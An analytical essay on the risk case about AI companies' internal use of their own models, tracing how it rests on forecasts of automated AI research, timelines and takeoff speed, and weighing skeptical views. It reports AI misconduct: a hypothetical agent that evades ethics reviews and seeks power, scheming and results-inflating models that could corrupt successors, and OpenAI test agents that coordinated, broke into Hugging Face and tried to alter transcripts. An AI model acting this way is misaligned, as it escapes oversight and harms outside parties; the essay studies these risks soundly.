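# How the risk case about AI companies' internal use of their models depends on forecasts of automated AI research

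## What the risk case claims and where it needs a forecast

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that developed it, whether or not the company ever releases the model. It includes use by staff and by autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction). Public deployment means making a model available to people outside the company through an app, a programming interface or downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). AI companies and outside testers have built most of their safety checks around public deployment. Since early 2025, a number of researchers have argued that these checks come too late because internal deployment carries the highest stakes of any use of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Their argument, the internal-deployment risk case, partly describes what companies already do, but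 the rest depends on forecasts about automated AI research, in which AI systems do some or all of the research and engineering that produce better AI systems.

A company typically gives a newly trained model to its own engineers weeks or months before customers get it, so the model may already have helped to build its successor by the time outsiders first try it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). During this period, agents can write the code that will train the next model, launch experiments on the company's computers and analyze the results. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists further "privileged tasks", including generating training data, evaluating models and maintaining the company's core infrastructure. Anthropic's *When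 AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it was merging into its codebase as of May 2026. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

### From METR's warning to Apollo's report

METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, made an early version of the argument in January 2025. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticized safety policies that rely on testing a model shortly before release, because those tests can't prevent harm that happens earlier. Cars and toys mainly endanger the customers who use them, but METR argued that merely possessing a powerful AI model or using it in-house can endanger people who never use it. Thieves could take the weights, or the algorithmic secrets needed to build a similar model. Employees could misuse the model for ideological or practical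 reasons. Agents with goals that nobody intended could sabotage research, copy their own weights off the company's hardware or win over human supporters.

METR still thought release testing was probably necessary, for instance to guard against criminals who would use a public model for cyberattacks. It wanted companies to add tests before wide internal use, improve security and monitoring, and disclose more. It also pointed out that a company can end the risk from public access by withdrawing the model, and the risk from internal use by stopping that use, but thieves can steal the weights as long as the weights exist.

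A company could face theft, insider misuse and misbehaving agents even if AI research did not accelerate. But METR did not try to show that these dangers exceed those of public use.

Three months later, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, made the stronger claim that internal deployment could pose greater risks than the systems companies had released until then. It described two routes to disaster, both driven by automated AI research.

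The first is loss of control. A company uses a model for AI research, and the model helps produce a better one. The company promptly switches to the better model to keep its lead, and each switch leaves less time for checking. If one of these models is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, research work would give it much of what it needs: computing power, the company's code, and perhaps permission to change the software that trains its successors or monitors its own behavior. Stix and colleagues illustrated this with an agent whose mission is to "improve AI R&D". It starts by cutting training costs to a third and earns more autonomy, then meets ethics reviews and human objections. If it works around them and gets results, the training process rewards the workaround along with the results. After enough rounds, the agent habitually seeks power and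 evades oversight, and it may be too embedded in the company's systems for anyone to remove. The example is hypothetical. The evidence of scheming that the team could cite in April 2025 came from controlled tests, in which the models schemed incompetently.

The second route is an undetected concentration of power, which could happen even if every model does as its users ask. A company's AI improves so quickly that the company's leaders gain abilities usually found only in states, such as advanced cyberweapons and sophisticated intelligence analysis. Stix and colleagues stressed that better software could supply most of the gains, so no surge in data-center construction would warn outsiders. A few executives with sole access to such a system might need hardly any human conspirators, whereas a traditional coup needs many.

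The worry has since spread beyond AI-safety circles. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, called for safeguards that cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors" as well as public releases.

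### The six premises

Put together, these writings yield an argument with six premises. The label after each marks whether it describes the present or predicts the future.

1. Companies use their strongest models internally before anyone outside has them. (Present.)
2. Those models speed up AI research. (Present, though researchers dispute the size of the effect.)
3. The speed-up compounds: better models make research faster, and faster research brings still better models sooner. (Forecast.)
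4. Internal models pull far ahead of public ones. (Forecast.)
5. Oversight, by the company's own staff and by governments, fails to keep pace. (Partly present, mostly forecast.)
6. The resulting harm exceeds the harm from public use. (Forecast.)

Premise 1 is the least controversial because it follows from the usual order of events at an AI company. Premise 2 needs more care because people use "AI speeds up research" to mean at least two different quantities.

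### What "faster" means

A progress speed-up is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did before AI contributed much to the research. Labor uplift is how many times faster human researchers would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. Labor uplift is usually much larger than the progress speed-up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compares a labor uplift of ten to a time bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because ten people get less than ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one person.

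Cotra, who works at METR, also explains why the two numbers differ. She measures capability by effective compute, which is training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. Researchers directly improve only the algorithms. Suppose compute and algorithms each contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so algorithmic progress must triple. If algorithms initially contributed two-thirds of the growth, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast.

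Labor is in turn only one input to better algorithms, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labor and experiment compute matter about equally, and labor must rise by the square of the desired acceleration. She assumes algorithms must improve two to three times as fast, which requires four to nine times as much labor. She adjusts this upward because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times as much labor. She calls this figure very uncertain, and a different weight on experiment compute would change it considerably.

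In the Apollo report, Stix and colleagues assumed that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and imagined an AI system that raises this to nine times. They described this as tripling the rate of progress, since the yearly multiplier goes from three to nine. But a ninefold gain is two threefold gains in a row, so the company would make an ordinary year's algorithmic progress in six months, which is twice as fast. Overall capabilities would speed up by less than a factor of two unless compute growth also accelerated, because the calculation applies only to algorithms.

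Measuring a progress speed-up also requires a scale for capability. Single benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, work poorly over long periods because scores stop rising once the best models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score. Its statistical method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. The method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so a model scores higher for doing well on harder tests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 at its medium setting. The zero point is arbitrary, so these scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, but the rise in points per year can be informative.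 According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, the method can detect rapid accelerations of the kind that automated AI research might cause.

Anthropic maintains its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. A reference page titled *Epoch AI* reports that it uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to the company. Few results link the internal data to the public data, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable. The AECI can show whether Anthropic is progressing faster than it used to, but it is poorly suited to measuring how far Anthropic's unreleased models are ahead of a competitor's public ones.

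The main public evidence for premise 2 comes from the AECI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities at Anthropic had recently been improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

### Timing and takeoff

Premise 3 is that the speed-up compounds, with each improvement in the models making the next one come sooner. This goes beyond any speed-up that METR could measure in 2026, since a company might double its pace and then stay at double or slip back. In the extreme, compounding leads to an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI so fast that years of progress take months or less. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from matching the best human AI researchers to far exceeding people at most tasks.

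Forecasts of timing differ from forecasts of takeoff speed, though people often conflate them. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) separated the two by defining two thresholds. A company crosses the first when going without AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. It crosses the second when agents can improve AI to catastrophic capabilities quickly, say within a year, with limited compute and help from only a handful of people. The authors thought companies might soon cross the first threshold, but wrote that the second "may never be crossed", because software advances alone might not produce rapid improvement with so few resources.

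Two imaginary companies show the difference between how soon research is automated and how fast the gains then compound. The first automates its research in 2027, the second in 2035. At both, automation initially doubles the pace, so a year's worth of progress at the old speed takes six months. At the first company, finding good ideas then gets harder faster than the agents improve, and each further year's worth takes 20% longer than the one before: 7.2 months, then 8.6, 10.4 and 12.4. Five years' worth of progress takes about 45 months, and by the end the company is back to roughly its old pace. At the second company, each further year's worth takes half as long as the one before, so five years' worth takes less than twelve months.

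A forecaster could predict the date of automation exactly and still know little about what follows. OpenAI's goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 concerns only timing. The takeoff depends heavily on the returns to research effort, written *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

### How a lead becomes a danger

The two companies also help explain premise 4. The calendar gap is the time between a model's wide use inside its developer and the public release of an equally capable model. The capability gap is how much more capable the best internal model is than the best public one at a given time. If both companies release every model exactly three months after wide internal use begins, and no competitor releases an equally capable model sooner, the calendar gap stays at three months. At the first company, the capability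 gap starts at half a year's worth of progress at the old speed and shrinks to about a quarter of a year's worth. At the second, it grows to just over three years' worth by the end of the fifth step.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the same point about a constant delay, but he also expects the delay to lengthen. Releasing a model slows research because it takes legal review, user interfaces, misuse filters and extra training for things that customers want and researchers do not, such as designing slides. He thinks that a company racing toward superintelligence would see little reason to bother. Revenue from releases, leaks by insiders and the industry's habit of boasting work against such secrecy. All three came up in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).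 Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in those interviews, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public deployment. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but the answers show that premise 4 is a prediction on which even insiders disagree.

Premise 5 is partly about the present. Clymer and colleagues define "adaptation lag" as safety measures and government responses trailing behind fast-changing capabilities, and they thought it was arguably already a problem in 2025. The American and British government institutes that test AI then examined models only before external deployment and had no way to track what companies ran internally. Anthropic's chief executive accepts much of the premise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress so that risk prevention could keep up. Two months later he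 announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it for research on more capable ones. The mathematician Häggström (2026) judged that wait wholly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

Oversight can be slow without catastrophe being likely yet. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July 2026 were low, although it finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The risk case is therefore mainly about what later models will do, under oversight that may or may not have improved by then.

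Premise 6 takes the argument from "internal deployment is dangerous" to "internal deployment is the most dangerous use". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for the news site Axios that employees of both companies fear some unreleased models are too unsafe to release. Patel sees this as a reason to worry more about how the companies themselves use the models. If a company's monitors cannot catch a model helping a stranger to build a bioweapon, he argues, they cannot catch a swarm of agents corrupting the next model's training data either. In his view, the problems a company must solve before a safe release are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build its successor.

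The argument is a good one against companies that treat an unreleased model as safe, but it does less to establish premise 6. Millions of people use a public model, some of them determined to do harm, while an internal model is used only by a few thousand employees and the agents they supervise. Weak controls could therefore fail more often in public, even if each internal failure were worse. How much worse depends on how far the company's internal models are ahead of those available outside. If a rogue agent escaped, outside defenders would have tools nearly as good as the agent if the company were a few months of ordinary progress ahead, but not if it were three years ahead.

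## The short-timeline view: fast automation puts the highest stakes inside the companies

People who hold the short-timeline view expect AI systems to take over most AI research within a few years, and they expect the gains to compound after that. If they are right, the most important AI system is the one a company uses to develop its successor, and customers may never use that system. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make a careful case for taking this possibility seriously. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are two of the founders of modern AI, as well as OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

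### From copied researchers to inherited flaws

A company can run as many copies of an expert-level research model as its computers allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match human experts at AI research, with running costs similar to today's, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. Research would not speed up in proportion, but Chan and colleagues suggest that, conversely, progress would probably slow dramatically if there were only a tenth as many human researchers as today.

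These copies would work on the company's own code and unpublished methods, so increasing research labor this way would also increase internal deployment.

Progress could then come from software alone. Better chips take years of manufacturing and construction, but a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once. After full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the AI workforce by 100 within months or years, according to Chan and colleagues. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. One calculation in the paper suggests that the pace of progress could also rise tenfold within about 18 months. If it did, a company could go through several generations of models between two public releases, and many more in the time a legislature takes to pass a law.

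Few people would see this happen. Academics, journalists and competitors can search a public model for faults, but outsiders learn about internal models mostly from what the company chooses to tell them. Chan and colleagues found that mandatory reporting rules either cover internal research use inadequately or do not specify which indicators companies must report.

Automation would also leave fewer people inside the company to see what its AI systems are doing. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a professor who said that once people become the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means." A position paper, *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, tries to estimate how much research output the remaining people would have to supervise. As a rough illustration, a company with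 5,000 technical staff and a million AI researchers would have 200 AI researchers for every person, each producing work faster than the person could read it. The staff would need other AI systems to do most of the checking, and nobody yet knows how to make that reliable.

Mistakes could also outlive the model that made them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the more of the work AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next. Suppose a model has learned to make its results look better than they are. If a customer catches it doing this, the damage is one bad piece of work, and the company can retrain or withdraw the model. If the same model is testing new training methods, it may report that a flawed method works, and the company may use that method to train the next model. The flaw could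 then persist after the first model is retired and reach the public when the company releases a later one. A model with goals of its own might pass on flaws deliberately, and Chan and colleagues warn that such systems could "poison" the development of their successors.

All of this depends on how fast AI progresses once research is automated. Early automation adds to the danger because people will have had less time to improve security, law and methods of oversight. An incident in 2026 shows how much work remained. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 internal agents to work on tests of hacking ability, each supposedly isolated from the others. As Chan and colleagues recount, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with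 the transcripts of their actions.

The incident shows that internal agents could harm an outside company before any customer was involved. It is not an example of a model corrupting its successor, because the agents were taking a test. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, although most are not known to have caused real-world harm.

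### What the September 2026 warning concedes and asks for

Some of the harm Chan and colleagues fear would come through public use. Faster progress would bring AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons sooner and leave society less time to prepare. AI might speed up the design of a virus and a vaccine equally, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each recipient. An attacker could use a public model or a stolen one.

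The other two risks in the paper, loss of human control and the erosion of checks on power, resemble the two routes to disaster in the Apollo report and have more to do with internal deployment. For example, people with privileged access to a system might use it to persuade key decision-makers, or a government might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Rivals who expected this might threaten to strike first.

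The authors do not claim that an intelligence explosion will happen, and they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They name four things that could slow the process: good ideas getting harder to find, shortages of computing power or data, tasks that resist automation, and steps that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. They lack empirical data on which tasks will be hard to automate and direct evidence on how much the slow steps would matter. As of September 2026, they thought automation had not yet raised productivity enough to set off an explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close. They cite tentative extrapolations in which AI systems can carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

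They are also cautious about the consequences. AI systems might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before they are superhuman at everything, which would give society more time. Even a generally superhuman system might not speed up technology much if it had to wait for physical experiments, scarce materials and regulators. AI could also accelerate safety research, and its spread to many actors could help preserve checks on power. They still claim that the possibility of an explosion is serious enough to prepare for, and that governments must prepare in advance because progress during one would outrun normal policymaking.

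They first ask for information. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a summary from the research organization where Chan works, proposes placing auditors inside the leading companies and requiring regular reports. Companies would disclose how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, how they divide research spending, and whether AI systems take part in high-stakes research decisions. The full paper also lists procedures for deciding when to widen internal deployment and reports of incidents involving internal systems among the information companies would disclose.

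The paper also recommends that governments develop ways to steer or restrain an explosion. The options include safety requirements that a company must meet before continuing development, a speed limit on capability growth, and the power to shut down dangerous experiments. Governments could also require companies to do automated research on networks cut off from the internet. They could negotiate agreements to slow down together and develop tools in advance to verify compliance. The paper also calls for emergency plans for events such as a major cyberattack or a loss of control, and for ways for citizens and the branches of government to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI.

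Some of these proposals depend on the forecast more than others. Reporting rules would be useful even if research never accelerated much, because the reports would show that it hadn't. A speed limit is harder to justify without a real prospect of an explosion, since it would also delay the medical and scientific benefits expected from AI.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The best-known attempts to put dates on this process come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April, is a detailed story of how AI might develop over the following years. Its turning point is the arrival of the "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company can do, much faster and more cheaply. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* dates this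 to March 2027, and in the story superintelligence follows within the year.

Many readers took the title as a prediction. The authors later added a note explaining that 2027 had been the single most likely year, and that their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds of something having happened, were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder. The group's model had given December 2028, and he
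chose a later date to allow for mistakes in the model.

On December 31, 2025, the AI Futures Project published a rebuilt model with a slightly easier milestone, the Automated Coder. This is an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median forecast for it was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April, Lifland had expected even the harder milestone sooner than that. The new model relied on METR's "time horizons", which measure the length of the coding tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. The group's first scoring of its predictions, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), also suggested that the original scenario had been too fast. It found in February that progress on measurable quantities had been running at about 65% of the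 scenario's pace.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. After METR revised its measurements and new models kept to the fast trend that began in 2024, both forecasters concluded that time horizons were doubling about every four months, instead of the five and a half they had previously assumed.

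Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder. He had thought that it would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him so much that he cut this to one year. A factor of three is about 1.6 doublings, so at his doubling time this change alone would bring the date forward by roughly six months, about a third of the total shift.

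In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier but changed their method. They now thought time horizons had serious weaknesses, above all because nobody knew which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. They preferred coding uplift, which is labor uplift for software engineering alone. They assumed that the uplift minus one, the part of the speed that AI adds, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that engineers were working at twice their unaided speed, that the added part doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The added part therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and points to the spring of 2028.

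The calculation is simple, but its result is very sensitive to the inputs. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at four. With that starting value and the three-and-a-half-month doubling time the group derived from the staff surveys, the same formula gives early 2027. Kokotajlo chose more cautious numbers partly because employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and partly out of deference to colleagues. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model was too confident, so he lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

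Less than three months later, the group abandoned these dates. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, every author thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is more demanding than the Automated Coder. A company reaches it when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it sooner than any of his co-authors, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The November update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

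The main reason was METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and the forecasters took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of an effect that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

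The group then tried several ways of projecting from the new estimate. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments, gave July or September 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. A projection of the share of Anthropic's research that AI could do gave late 2027, and one based on staff reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. When the group kept only the simulated futures from its old model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. The median moved later when the simulations also had to match a smaller speed-up in May.

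They concluded that the industry urgently needed to pause or slow down because no company was on track to align such a system, meaning to ensure it would pursue the goals its developers intended. They also thought China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. They warned that their modeling might contain errors because they had published it in a hurry, but they considered it very unlikely that any error would undermine the main conclusions.

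### How far to trust the dates

These revisions are a reason to distrust any particular date. In April 2026, Lifland gave even odds that AI would be able to replace software engineers by mid-2030. By November, he thought that in 2027 AI would probably be able to replace researchers, which is harder.

The group has rightly moved its dates in both directions as the evidence changed, but each revision has leaned heavily on the newest indicator. In April, the group considered time horizons the best single piece of evidence about coding automation. By August it preferred uplift, and in November it gave the most weight to one report about one company. METR itself would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. At 1.3 times, attributing the same share to AI would leave a speed-up of only about 1.2.

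Agreement between methods has not been much of a safeguard either. In August, Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because three methods had independently produced nearly the same date. The estimate that his model had rated so unlikely came out less than three months later. Several methods roughly agreed again in November, but some of them use the same data from Anthropic, so they could all be wrong together.

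None of this shows that the true date is later than the group thinks. Its most recent large error was to expect too little acceleration. With more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the pace of events from 65% to about 75% of the pace in the April 2025 scenario. If the November estimate is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. On that measure, the scenario has been more accurate than the more cautious model that followed it.

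Other people who take short timelines seriously reacted to the November update in different ways. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and had called for a pause. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He argued that a good plan must not need more time than that, but must also still work if the crucial events come later.

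The new dates also don't settle how much would follow from automated research. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) pointed out that METR had studied progress towards automating AI research, and that many people with long timelines mainly doubt the next step, from superhuman AI researchers to AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything. If that step needs data from other fields that takes a long time to collect, faster AI research will not remove the obstacle. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), one of the 22 signatories of the September warning, called METR's evidence a strong reason to expect full automation sooner and a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards.

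### Researchers inside and outside the companies

Beyond the forecasters, much of the support for the short-timeline view comes from people who build these systems. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had previously done so. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, although 16 of the transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. Some participants evidently thought the risk was serious without being convinced that growth would be explosive.

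The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. The academics more often thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs, for instance in judging which unusual ideas are worth pursuing. Company researchers said their colleagues regularly discussed recursive improvement and their leaders encouraged this. Some academics had barely considered it, and one PhD student said anyone who raised the subject risked ridicule as "a bit of a crackpot".

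Half of the 20 participants with a clear view on the matter expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and six gave mixed answers, with some expecting it to vary by company. (The paper's abstract gives a higher number, 17 of 25, for participants who expected companies or governments to reserve such systems *increasingly* for internal use, which is a weaker prediction.)

The most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. Participants in 10 interviews mentioned that computing power used to serve customers can't be used for research. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries, in which case selling access would be a poor use of it. Others thought a company might keep its best model and earn revenue by selling smaller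 ones trained on its outputs, so outsiders would see only the weaker versions.

However, participants in ten interviews thought companies would need to release models to satisfy investors. "Holding a model back is expensive," said a startup founder, who thought people overrated the chances of secrecy. Participants in seven interviews said governments might intervene to stop companies from keeping such systems to themselves.

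The study is better at explaining why researchers disagree than at measuring how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 accepted. They found ten of the 25 through professional contacts and recommendations, and seven through publications on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, so the sample probably overrepresents people who take that idea seriously. The first author developed the interview categories alone, and the team used Anthropic's Claude to sort participants' positions for the paper's charts. The interviews took place more than a year before METR's report, so opinions may have changed since.

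The divide between companies and universities raises the question of how much weight to give insiders. Besides Pachocki and Clark, at least three other signatories of the September warning had ties to AI companies. The economist Anton Korinek listed Anthropic as an affiliation, and Eric Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Stan (2026) noted in *The window for action may close* that Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor, is also a vice president at Meta. All the signatories wrote in a personal capacity.

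Insiders have information that other people lack, because they work with unreleased models and can see how much of the research those models already do. Their predictions have also been fairly accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that the public, expert forecasters and AI researchers had mostly expected too little. Company leaders had expected slightly too much: what they predicted for six months ahead tended to take between six and 18 months. Some of the people who wrote the warning were also asking governments to place auditors in their own companies and perhaps limit how fast those companies could move, which is some evidence that the warning was sincere.

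However, skeptical interview participants pointed out that talk of imminent superintelligence can help a company raise money, even when it comes as a warning. Company researchers themselves said that strong believers tend to leave universities for the leading companies, so agreement among insiders may partly reflect who chose to work there. The companies also supply much of the evidence. The warning's most striking recent figure comes from Anthropic, which reported that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Outsiders cannot easily check such numbers, which is one reason the warning calls for mandatory reporting.

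Inside knowledge also helps more with predicting when automation will arrive than with predicting whether the gains will then compound. An engineer at Anthropic or OpenAI can see whether agents are taking over a colleague's work, but no company has yet fully automated its research, so no employee has seen what happens afterward.

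## The skeptical view: slower progress leaves more of the risk in public use

Skeptics of the internal-deployment risk case disagree about when AI will do most AI research and what will happen once it does. Some think full automation is a long way off. Others think it could come soon but would not set off an intelligence explosion. A third group expects AI to become enormously capable, perhaps quickly, but doubts that the world outside the companies will change nearly as fast. Each view undermines a different part of the risk case, though people tend to treat them as one.

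### What each kind of skeptic denies

People who expect automation to come late can accept the logic of the risk case. They think AI has so far taken over the easier work, such as coding and running experiments, and that deciding what is worth studying will take much longer to automate. In Field and colleagues' interviews, academics leaned towards this view more often than company researchers did. A late forecast mainly weakens premise 5, that oversight fails to keep pace, because a government with fifteen years to prepare can train inspectors, pass laws and learn from small accidents. But later automation only postpones the danger. The imaginary company that automated its research in 2035 still made five years' worth of progress in less than twelve months.

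People who expect automation without an explosion reject premise 3, that the speed-up compounds. Good ideas may get harder to find, or researchers may run short of computing power for experiments. Premise 4 is then much weaker too, because if companies keep releasing their models promptly, public models stay nearly as good as internal ones, and outsiders can use them to prepare.

People who expect slow effects can accept the first four premises and still deny premise 6, that the harm from internal use exceeds the harm from public use. For example, a company whose model designs a promising drug in an afternoon must still spend years on clinical trials. On this view, most of AI's effects, good and bad, will come through the people and organizations that use it, nearly all of which are outside the company.

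### Fast progress, slow change

The best-known version of the view that AI's effects will come slowly began with *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they objected to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They also distinguished between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt those products, which usually takes longest. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and work around them, which took decades.

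This essay's view does not depend on slow technical progress. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out its current version in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announced STABL, a research organization based on that position. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they expect the pace of society's transformation to depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on progress in the models.

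Kapoor and colleagues place themselves on a chart that plots how seriously someone takes AI's potential against how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. AI executives who predict a century of progress within a few years score high on potential and low on bottlenecks, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing down the models as the main way to keep society safe. People who want technology to fit around existing professions and rules score high on bottlenecks and low on potential. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both seriously.

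Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Enthusiasts claim that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases, and doubters reply that the slow part has always been clinical trials, which take years, rather than drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the doubters about trials but ask whether testing could be sped up, for instance through computer simulation or regulatory reform. They therefore treat the bottlenecks as changeable, so their forecast of slow effects depends partly on how well institutions reform.

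This view challenges the risk case in two ways. First, Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which conflicts with premise 4. If many people will have access to dangerous abilities anyway, tight control inside a few companies can't be the main defense. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defenses, of which aligning the models is only one, and they consider resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents, the most neglected. Second, the bottlenecks make it harder to turn a technical lead into power, because a company with a superhuman model would still need factories, suppliers, permits and the cooperation of many people.

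The second point is weaker for harms that need nobody's cooperation. A hospital decides whether to adopt an AI system, but OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's network without its permission. Thieves who steal a model's weights don't need to wait for customers either. If capabilities improve quickly, slow institutions also support premise 5, because regulators and security teams would be slow to adapt too. Kapoor and colleagues accept that institutions need serious reform, and they want early warnings of AI improving itself. Their argument is good against expecting a breakthrough inside a company to transform the economy within months, but weaker against expecting it to cause a disaster.

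### Why general ability might require public use

Reed (2026) makes a different argument in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepting that AI may soon automate AI research but claiming that automated researchers shut inside a data center would get better at AI research and not much else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed thinks an isolated AI improving itself against tests would seem to approach superintelligence while mostly learning to do well on the tests.

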